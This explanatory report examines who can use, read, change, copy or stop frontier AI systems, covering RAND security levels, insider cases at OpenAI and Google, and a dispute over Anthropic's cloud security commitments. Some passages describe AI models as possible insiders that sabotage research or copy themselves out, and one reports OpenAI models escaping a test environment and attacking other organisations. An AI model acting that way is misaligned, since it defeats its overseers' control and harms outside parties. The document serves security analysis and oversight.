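# Who can access and control a frontier AI system in practice

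## The parts of a frontier AI system and the kinds of access to them

A frontier AI system is a computer system built around an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train such models and decide how to offer them. On paper the system belongs to the developer alone, but in practice several groups can affect it, usually in different ways. The developer's staff work on it, cloud companies often run the computers it runs on, investors vote on who leads the company, customers give the model tasks, and governments issue orders about it. Several public disputes in 2025 and 2026, including those over xAI's chatbot Grok and Anthropic's Claude models, were about who could do what to these systems.

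### What the system consists of

The weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, matter most for control. For a frontier model they take up terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: the data, the refinements to the algorithms, and computing that cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing the weights would mean paying for all of that again, but someone with a copy needs only the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into) and computers to run the model on.

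Those computers are an expensive part of the system in their own right. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta has published, takes at least eight specialised chips at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of a server. The paper argues that releasing a part is different from giving people access to it, because most people cannot run the model even though its weights are available to download. Outsiders cannot host closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at all, so they send their requests to machines that the developer has arranged.

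The system also includes training data and code. The developer's control over the data is fairly loose, since much of it comes from public websites or commercial sellers. The code includes the programs that train the model and those that serve it to users. A deployed model also has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary text that the developer gives it before any user writes to it. Someone who edits the system prompt can change how the model behaves for every user at once without changing the weights.

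Logs are stored records of what users asked and what the model answered and did. Developers also keep other records, such as which account opened the weights and when. RAND expects even the least protected companies to take this precaution.

The last part is the know-how in people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. Some of these insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others can be explained in a few sentences of conversation. The same training recipe can exist in a program, an internal document and its inventors' memories at the same time, so protecting only one of these does not protect the recipe.

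### Five kinds of access

People do five quite different things to these parts.

- **Use** means giving the model tasks. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form is using it.
- **Read** means seeing the system's code, documents or records. A support worker who opens a customer's stored conversation to look into a complaint is reading.
- **Change** means altering how the model behaves, as an employee does who edits the system prompt so that answers come out shorter.
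- **Copy** means taking the weights. An engineer who duplicates a model onto a new data centre is copying it, quite legitimately.
- **Stop** means switching the system off. The engineer on night duty who takes a faulty model offline has this kind of access.

Having one kind of access usually does not give someone the others. A customer can use a model without having access to its weights. A shareholder can vote on who sits on the board, and through the board influence nearly everything the company does, but cannot log in to its systems. A regulator may have the power to order a model off the market but no right to read the logs needed to judge whether the order was warranted.

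This separation can also apply within a research team. RAND recommends, among other arrangements, that researchers train a model further through an interface that lets them send data in and get results back without access to the weights, so that they can change the model but not copy it. RAND adds that much existing research software instead gives its users the full weights.

Copying is the exception, because it brings other kinds of access with it. Whoever has a copy and enough computers can use the model and change it at will, and the developer cannot shut that copy down. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that a thief could remove the developer's safety training. This is why the security literature covers copying far more than the other four kinds of access.

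### Authorised access and practical control

Authorised access is access that the developer has granted to a person or body. Practical control is what a person or body could make happen to the system, whether or not anyone granted them that control. Organisation charts and contracts show authorised access, but practical control is harder to establish from outside and often comes to light only when someone exercises it.

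People can have more access than they were authorised to have. In the same talk, Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on AI security, said that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' own laptops. A company may have meant only to let such a researcher study the model, but the researcher could also keep a copy. People with no authorisation at all can also get access. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Anyone who obtained that access could have used models that xAI had never offered them.

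Practical control can also be narrower than authorisation, even when a developer has full authority over a model on its own machines. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that people familiar with both companies' internal debates describe their strongest models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests.

Authorisation applies to acts as well as people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat an employee who is entitled to know a technique but passes it to an outsider as acting without authorisation. Counting the people a company trusts therefore doesn't show how many things they could do with that trust.

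### RAND's five security levels

How well a developer can limit practical control to authorised people depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's scale, SL1 to SL5, grades a developer's protection of its model weights by the strongest attacker that protection could withstand. RAND describes each class of attacker by the rough size of its operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the same classes in 2026.

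| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money and skill but real access |
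| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable states can mount more than a hundred operations a year of the size SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the size SL5 is meant to stop. It says that a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim this. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

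The step from SL2 to SL3 is the important one for who controls a system, because insiders appear on the scale only at SL3. An insider is anyone whose job gives them access to the system or its surroundings, though exactly who counts is disputed. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5, quoted by Delaney and Acharya, stated that the model had "been aligned with RAND SL2". That claim covered opportunistic outsiders but not dishonest employees.

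Companies rarely say which security level (SL) they have reached. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well below. She said this was her own estimate, based on her dealings with the companies, and it is now a year and a half old.

The scale is based more on expert judgement than on measurement. RAND interviewed 32 people from AI companies, the security industry and government. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the upper levels, with opinions ranging from the view that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

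### How many people should reach the weights

RAND's advice for SL3 includes cutting the number of people with authorised access to the weights. At most 100 people should be able to run their own code against the weights through a channel that limits how much information comes out. At most 50 should be able to work on the weights directly, on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. The public can still use the model through the developer's ordinary service.

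All of these figures describe the same model. A company under questioning could truthfully say that twenty people have access to it or that anyone with an account does, and could choose whichever answer suited it. A count of people with access therefore needs to specify the kind of access.

Counting the people with the technical ability to copy the weights can still mislead. Under RAND's proposal, each full copy also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, so none of the twenty people with the technical ability has the authority to act alone. Any one of them might still have practical control if the approval step is only a policy. If software enforces it, the relevant number is how many people would have to conspire to make a copy.

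The experts RAND consulted disagreed about these caps more than about most topics. Some insisted that weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell much further, to the "low tens". Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the harm to research. RAND suggests giving most researchers restricted interfaces, so that fewer of them need direct access to the weights. It does not derive the figures of 100, 50 and 20 from any calculation, and they are best read as a considered suggestion about orders of magnitude. The figures are benchmarks, and no evidence shows how many people at any particular company could reach the weights in 2024 or can now.

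### Know-how is harder to confine

If caps of this kind work, it is because weights are one large file. RAND said in 2024 that it had left out architecture and code partly because they are so much smaller, and partly because many more employees need to know them. The July 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addresses the harder problem of protecting such insights. It draws on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts, and sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker. It lists 44 ways an insight could get out, compared with 38 for weights in the RAND report, and the experts were most worried about the ones that involve people.

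Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model immediately, but it will become outdated. A stolen training method doesn't provide a model to run, but the thief can use it on successive generations of models if they also have the computers, data and engineers. The study found that better algorithms together halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023.

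The main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. At ISL3 it is a formal system with membership lists for each compartment. At ISL4 the company separates the compartments cryptographically, aiming to prevent any single insider from assembling the complete set of insights. At ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments or work on the protected insights from home, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

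A present-day AI company seems unlikely to accept that last list. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, as the study acknowledges, and its experts disagreed about whether the protection would justify the disruption. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. It could then know quite precisely who can copy its model but have only a vague idea of who could help a rival build the next one.

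### The draft standard for SL5

RAND described SL5 without expecting anyone to reach it soon. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, brings together engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. By 2028 or 2029, it wants developers to be able to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, version 0.1, and covers the measures that take years to prepare. Its many credited contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, but their involvement does not commit either company to adopting the standard.

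Much of the draft concerns buildings, networks and chips, but its rules about people bear more directly on control. The company would give every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. It would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level, with the interval shortening to 13 months at the highest. Only people at SenL-5 could enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Operations on the weights would also need approval from two people, one of them a custodian. Such a rule prevents any one person near the weights from acting alone, though it does not reduce the number of people near them.

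The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but suspect that it may fall short against a determined state. Companies might then need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart had argued against simply borrowing the American clearance system because it is too slow for the industry and a very high proportion of the technical staff are not US citizens. If companies do need the government's help with vetting, a state agency will have some control over privately owned models through its say in who can access them.

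The draft also treats AI models as possible insiders. A misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, and many defences against foreign states would also help against this. Later versions are meant to add measures aimed specifically at such models.

### Models the public cannot use

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a company to earn more from running its best model internally than from selling access to it. In her talk, Thiergart listed whether a developer could keep serving a model at all under SL5 as an unsolved problem. The models with the strictest protection might therefore have the fewest users.

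Part of this separation already exists. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya wrote that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had all spent months inside the companies that developed them before release. Safety testing accounts for some of that time. Competition is another reason to wait, because a model that speeds up research is worth more to its developer if rivals cannot rent it. Google's engineers, for example, had a coding assistant that was trained on the company's own data and unavailable to anyone outside. Delaney and Acharya thought the gap between internal and public models could widen and some important systems might never be released.

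The evidence since then supports them. In November 2026 Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. Her sources are anonymous, but public results support her report. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

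A vast number of people can use a public model, but only a few can change or copy it. Only employees and testers invited by the company can use an unreleased model. Many of them are probably also altering it, since developers modify models often at this stage, and there are no customers to notice when its behaviour changes. Delaney and Acharya complained in 2025 that unreleased systems were invisible to the public, policymakers and outside auditors, and that the US government's evaluations of models before release were voluntary. A government order that only bars a company from selling a model does not stop the company's own researchers from using it.

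Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether future frontier models should stay internal permanently. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because its responsibility also covers how it uses models itself. One idea is that the companies would keep their strongest models internal and sell products based on them, in science, mathematics or business software. Customers would get some of the models' capabilities, while only a few people inside each company would have access to the models themselves, which would create political risk.

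## What OpenAI's employees could see, and the recording-device case

Outsiders rarely learn how much a developer's own employees can see or take, but a criminal case against an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 made some of this public. Prosecutors accuse him of trying to record conversations in an executive meeting room. OpenAI has found no sign that he took model weights.

### The charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan

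On 9 October, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The US Department of Justice, in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), announced a single charge of "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications, which covers attempts as well as successful interceptions. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), and the allegations remain unproven. If a jury convicts him, he faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

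According to the complaint, on 30 September OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. People often used the room for meetings about unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or attend those meetings.

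The room had no camera at the time. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, according to the Associated Press report *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI then installed a camera there, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television in early October. Prosecutors also say he left a bag containing his wallet and a second recorder in another room. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to examine the device and work out who planted it.

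The company fired him and said it had no indications "at this time" of his "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating" weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't rule out appropriate access, and an engineer can read a good deal of source code appropriately. The FBI was also still investigating, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in reassuring customers. But prosecutors have charged nothing that contradicts the statement. The alleged plan targeted the know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found so hard to confine, and it did not require access to the weights.

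### What he looked up

Prosecutors say Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees to search internal documents. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, cites a court filing about these searches. He allegedly looked for material on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and for the OpenAI officials most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The complaint also describes repeated questions to a "productivity tool", possibly the same one, about building addresses, meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars.

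Employees look up rooms and calendars every day, so most of these questions would have seemed ordinary on their own. The prosecution's case depends on the questions together with the device and the camera footage. For access, it matters more that an engineer who had joined the product team the year before could apparently ask about senior executives' travel and get useful answers. Before such tools existed, he would have had to know which document to open or which colleague to ask, and a colleague might have wondered why he wanted to know.

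### The Saudi contacts and the bail hearings

The reported link to Saudi Arabia comes mainly from the prosecutors' request to keep Alfozan in jail. *Ex-OpenAI employee accused of planting device appears to have Saudi backing* (Goudsward, 2026), a Reuters report, describes frequent messages between Alfozan and an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him for an AI role in the kingdom. One message said that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100". He was due to fly to Riyadh while on two months of parental leave. Prosecutors say his wife described the move as permanent for herself and the boy, and expected Alfozan to join them later.

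After the arrest, Alfozan's wife and son left the country. Prosecutors said that the Saudi government had paid for the original one-way tickets and that a Saudi military official booked replacements when the airline cancelled the flight. The defence replied that the official was the wife's brother-in-law, that she had left because of a visa problem, and that she planned to return. In an interview for *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026), Alfozan's lawyer said that the arrest had come as a surprise and that Alfozan was proud to work at OpenAI.

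Prosecutors did not charge the engineer with espionage. They wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 19 October the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, kept him in custody as a flight risk. At the hearing, Tse also questioned a letter in which the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay any bail, and compared it to a blank cheque.

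Five weeks later Tse changed his mind and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order to stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting.

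A bail ruling mostly concerns whether a defendant will return to court, so Tse's remark does not clear Alfozan of planting the recorder. But it does mean the case is weak evidence of a foreign state's reach into OpenAI. The case is stronger evidence about the company's internal arrangements, because OpenAI confirmed that it had found a hidden recorder in its office and that an employee had planted it.

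### The shared code store

Several former employees told Reuters that the device had not surprised them. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told the news agency that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could also see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The sources did not say how many employees had that access.

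Companies choose monorepos because engineers can reuse each other's work and change several connected programs at once, and newcomers can see how everything fits together. But permission to work on one part usually includes permission to read the rest. In the past, OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. Some employees worried that a determined person could find crucial information there.

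OpenAI replied that it held much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo contained neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, including the weights. One of Reuters' five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Both accounts can be true, because an engineer could have been unable to copy a model but still able to read about dozens of projects, some of which could have helped a competitor.

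The monorepo's size used to offer some protection. The sources described it as dense and complicated enough to deter some would-be attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. The staff search tool in the Alfozan case similarly made company documents easier to search. If an access list was drawn up when reading everything would have taken a person months, the people on it may now be able to find far more than was intended, even if nobody has been added.

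People outside OpenAI's staff could also get into the store. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, reached the monorepo in less than 72 hours through employee accounts they had compromised. They submitted one harmless proposed change to the code and stopped, without reading the source code or testing how much further they could go. Hacktron may not have been able to alter OpenAI's products, because an engineer normally has to approve a proposed change before it takes effect. But anyone with code access was a possible way in for an outsider. The researchers thought they could in theory also have reached employees' messages and emails, because people connect those services to their AI tools.

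### How many people could reach the weights

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many of its employees can directly use, change or copy its model weights. Each company has thousands of employees, but that total is a poor substitute because it includes salespeople and lawyers who have no reason to access the weights, and omits contractors and cloud staff who might access them. Outsiders therefore can't compare RAND's suggested caps with practice at either company.

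An example with invented numbers can still show why the number of people with access matters. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of betraying that trust in a given year, and these chances are independent. With *n* people and a yearly probability *p* for each, the probability that at least one betrays it in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That is 4.9% for 50 people and 63% for 1,000. Over ten years, the risk for 50 people is 39%, the same as for 500 people in one year.

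If two people must approve each operation on the weights, as in the draft SL5 standard, a theft would take at least two dishonest people in the same year. The probability therefore falls to 0.12% for 50 people, but only to 26% for 1,000. These figures still overstate the risk of a successful theft, because the two would also have to find each other and both have the right permissions.

The weak assumption is that employees would betray the company independently of one another. A foreign intelligence service may approach many employees at once, and layoffs or a bitter dispute over the company's direction could anger hundreds of people in the same month. If the chance of betrayal were zero in nine years out of ten but rose to 1% for every employee in the tenth, the average would still be 0.1% a year.

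| Invented example, chance per year | 50 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| At least one betrays, independent risks | 4.9% | 63% |
| At least two betray, independent risks | 0.12% | 26% |
| At least one betrays, risk concentrated in one year in ten | 3.9% | 10% |
| At least two betray, risk concentrated in one year in ten | 0.89% | 10% |

Concentrating the risk makes a single betrayal less likely, because betrayals cluster in the bad years. But for the group of 50 it makes a pair of betrayals more than seven times as likely, and the two-person rule exists to prevent such pairs. The rule works best against isolated opportunists and less well against an organised recruiter or a widely shared grievance. If the second person approves requests without checking them, the rule fails and a single dishonest employee is again enough.

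The two-person rule also covers only some kinds of access. Employees don't need a second person's approval to read a shared code store, query a staff search tool or walk past a meeting room, so the larger headcount is the relevant figure for those.

### The Google engineer Linwei Ding

A case at Google shows what an employee can take with read access alone. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019, and over about a year from May 2022 he copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets, and later expanded the indictment to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen counts.

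The files described the computing infrastructure behind Google's AI, including the design of its specialised chips and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer for training and running models. He did not take the weights of any finished model. While still working at Google, he had discussed a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founded another, which he told investors could build a comparable computing platform.

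Ding's job authorised him to read the material, though not to use it as he did, whereas Alfozan is accused of trying to hear conversations he had no right to attend. Ding also continued for months before Google acted, while OpenAI found the recorder about two days after someone planted it. A badge reader or a locked room might have hindered the alleged bugging but would have done little to stop Ding, because his copying looked much like work.

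The two cases are also very different in law. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to persuade the jury that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controlled. That offence carries up to 15 years in prison per count. The charge against Alfozan requires no proof of a foreign connection. Treating the two cases as one pattern of foreign infiltration would assume a connection that the government has not yet charged, let alone proved, in Alfozan's case.

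Ding's case also shows how colleagues can weaken a control without meaning to. While Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, making it appear that he was at work. The employee had their own access and was only doing a favour, but the scan created a false record. Safeguards that rely on a second person have to account for colleagues doing each other favours like this.

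### Staff use of unreleased models

Employees can also do things with the models that customers cannot. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described tests on "helpful-only" versions of their models, which the companies train to follow instructions without the usual refusals. They need these versions to find out how much a model could help with, say, a cyberattack, because testers learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses to answer. Public products usually also have separate filters that screen for dangerous requests, and testers may have to work without those too.

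This use is legitimate, but it means that for a time only people inside the company and those it invites can use the least restricted version of a new model. A tester with access could misuse the model without stealing the weights, so copying controls would not stop them. The companies have disclosed that these versions exist but have not published how many employees can use them or for which tasks outside testing. No one has reported that the staff tool in the Alfozan case ran on an unreleased model or lacked normal safeguards.

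California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The state exempts these summaries from public-records requests. Officials may therefore learn something about the risk, but the public still cannot see which employees have access to the models or what they do with them.

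### Employees as a check on their employer

Employees who could betray a developer are also best placed to notice when its leaders take risks. According to Reuters' sources, some OpenAI employees began raising security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They argued to top executives and the board of directors that the controls were lax enough for outsiders, including foreign governments, to obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some concluded from the response that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

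One such warning had become public earlier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said he had sent board members a memo about the company's poor protection against foreign theft, and that OpenAI later cited the memo when firing him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. Whatever the reason, his colleagues could see that someone who took security concerns to the board had lost his job, which may have discouraged others from doing the same.

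The pattern recurred in 2026, when two employees emailed senior executives to warn that the security of models under test was inadequate, as The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release its models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked other organisations. The employees had seen the problem in time but had no power to stop the tests.

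OpenAI has since partly changed course. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 2 November the company announced a "security sprint" with outside researchers from the start-up Cathedral Systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed this programme was working.

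Employees had complained for years, but the large reassignment came shortly after the models' escape had caused a public scandal. The warnings may well have shaped what the engineers did once they moved, but the timing suggests that it took the scandal to make the company move them. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, thinks competition is the reason, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

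When internal warnings fail, employees' main alternative is to go to the press. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's monorepo and the ignored emails comes from current or former employees, or people close to them, who talked to reporters. Such disclosures can embarrass a company into acting, but the sources are usually anonymous and outsiders can rarely check the details. Employees can also act together, as most of OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive. Acting together gives them considerable influence over who runs the company, but only when a large majority agree.

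SB 53 protects a narrower set of disclosures. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and pass the reports on to their directors and officers every quarter. If that rule had existed in 2022, OpenAI's board might have received the warnings about catastrophic risks routinely, without depending on which employees were willing to approach it.

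But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who found an alarming document in a shared code repository would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, but poor security is often legal. Neither law gives employees a general right to take a company's secrets to a newspaper.

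Tighter access could weaken this check. The higher insight security levels require developers to divide knowledge into compartments, so fewer people could copy a training method or pass it to a rival, but fewer could also recognise a dangerous experiment outside their own team. A developer could reduce this conflict by letting some safety staff and outside auditors read widely without being able to change or copy anything. It would then have to trust them with almost all the kinds of information that Ding took from Google.

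## Who can touch the cloud machines that run Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models largely on computers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A machine needs the model's weights loaded to answer a user's question, so every data centre that serves Claude holds a working copy of them. The cloud company owns the building, employs the technicians who replace faulty parts and decides who may enter. Renting computers therefore puts another company's staff and executives near the developer's weights, and the developer cannot hire or dismiss them.

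It is harder to say what these people could do, since physical access to a server doesn't necessarily let someone read its memory. Much of the public information on this comes from a November 2025 argument over whether Anthropic was keeping its own security commitment.

### The commitment and its footnote

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 14 May 2025. In it, Anthropic promised to meet its ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) for models above certain thresholds of dangerous capability. Under this standard, Anthropic would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and employees. The standard excluded state programmes that specifically target the company,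 and about ten other groups with state-level resources.

A footnote to the words "internal employees" limited Anthropic's promise to "basic" insider risk, excluding "sophisticated" insiders. It defined these as people who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". The label is misleading because it depends on access, not skill. Even a careless engineer would count as sophisticated if they could request temporary access to such a system.

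Anthropic widened the exclusion in May 2025, and later that month it applied the ASL-3 standard to a model for the first time. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The same page includes non-binding plans from October 2024 to replace standing access to the weights with temporary, approved access. That is sensible security, but under the footnote everyone eligible to request such access still counts as a sophisticated insider.

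### Habryka's argument

On 18 November 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude would also run in Microsoft's data centres. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI 143 Everything Everywhere All at Once*. All of Anthropic's main cloud suppliers were now also shareholders. The same day Oliver Habryka published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* on LessWrong, the online forum he runs. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument one or two months earlier.

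Habryka started from the promise to withstand corporate espionage teams, which made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude. Customers can use Claude in many regions of each company's cloud, so he inferred that the weights sat in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He also thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings, or entry records that the owner could not alter.

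Habryka inferred all of this as an outsider and presented much of it as his best guess. He was least sure about a postscript suggesting that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than the other two companies', which would let a wider range of attackers reach Claude now. He did not allege that anyone had tried. He complained that Anthropic was not doing what it had promised, though he did not think its choice was especially reckless.

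Several people found the scenario far-fetched. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, told Habryka on Twitter that such a theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and even odds that at least one of them had a team capable of it.

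He also described conditions that would make theft more tempting. Suppose that 30% of a company's market value depends on having the best model, and that stealing a rival's weights raises the chance of having it by 10 percentage points. The theft is then worth 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, it pays unless exposure would destroy more than 30% of that value. Hodak replied that executives facing prison do not reason like this. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's executives had committed emissions fraud with less to gain.

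The argument about motive doesn't settle whether Anthropic kept its promise, though. Anthropic promised to withstand certain classes of attacker, without limiting the promise to those with a good reason to attack. If Anthropic is safe from Microsoft only because Microsoft has too much to lose, it is relying on Microsoft's incentives rather than its own security.

### What Anthropic's employees replied

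Two Anthropic employees replied under the post. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka reported that Clinton later added, in a brief email, that the May change excluding sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

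Holden Karnofsky, who would later lead a rewrite of the policy, wrote that the May change put Habryka's scenario outside the policy's scope. He also doubted that any of the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. For models at that level, he worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he thought protection against opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that threat.

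This defence works only if people at Amazon, Google and Microsoft count as insiders. Karnofsky thought they naturally did, and cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka said he had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and that none of those outside Anthropic read the word that way. He argued that under Karnofsky's reading, Anthropic could give its weights to the head of a competing company without breaching its policy. Another commenter searched RAND's study of weight security and found that almost every passage about insider threats mentioned only employees, although one phrase implied a wider group.

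The policy's wording favours Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees", and elsewhere in the standard it committed to documenting how models would meet the criteria in a partner's environment. That commitment would make little sense if everyone at the partner with access to the machines were exempt. But security specialists often count contractors and suppliers as insiders, so Karnofsky's reading follows an existing use of the term.

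When questioned further, Karnofsky narrowed his definition to people with *authorised access to the weights*. He wrote that even after asking colleagues, he was not sure why the policy also referred to systems that process the weights. The difference matters a great deal in a data centre, where a technician may be able to reach a server running Claude without being authorised to see the weights. Under the narrower definition, that technician is not exempt, and Anthropic has promised to withstand an attack by them. Karnofsky's impression was that it could, but he said that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

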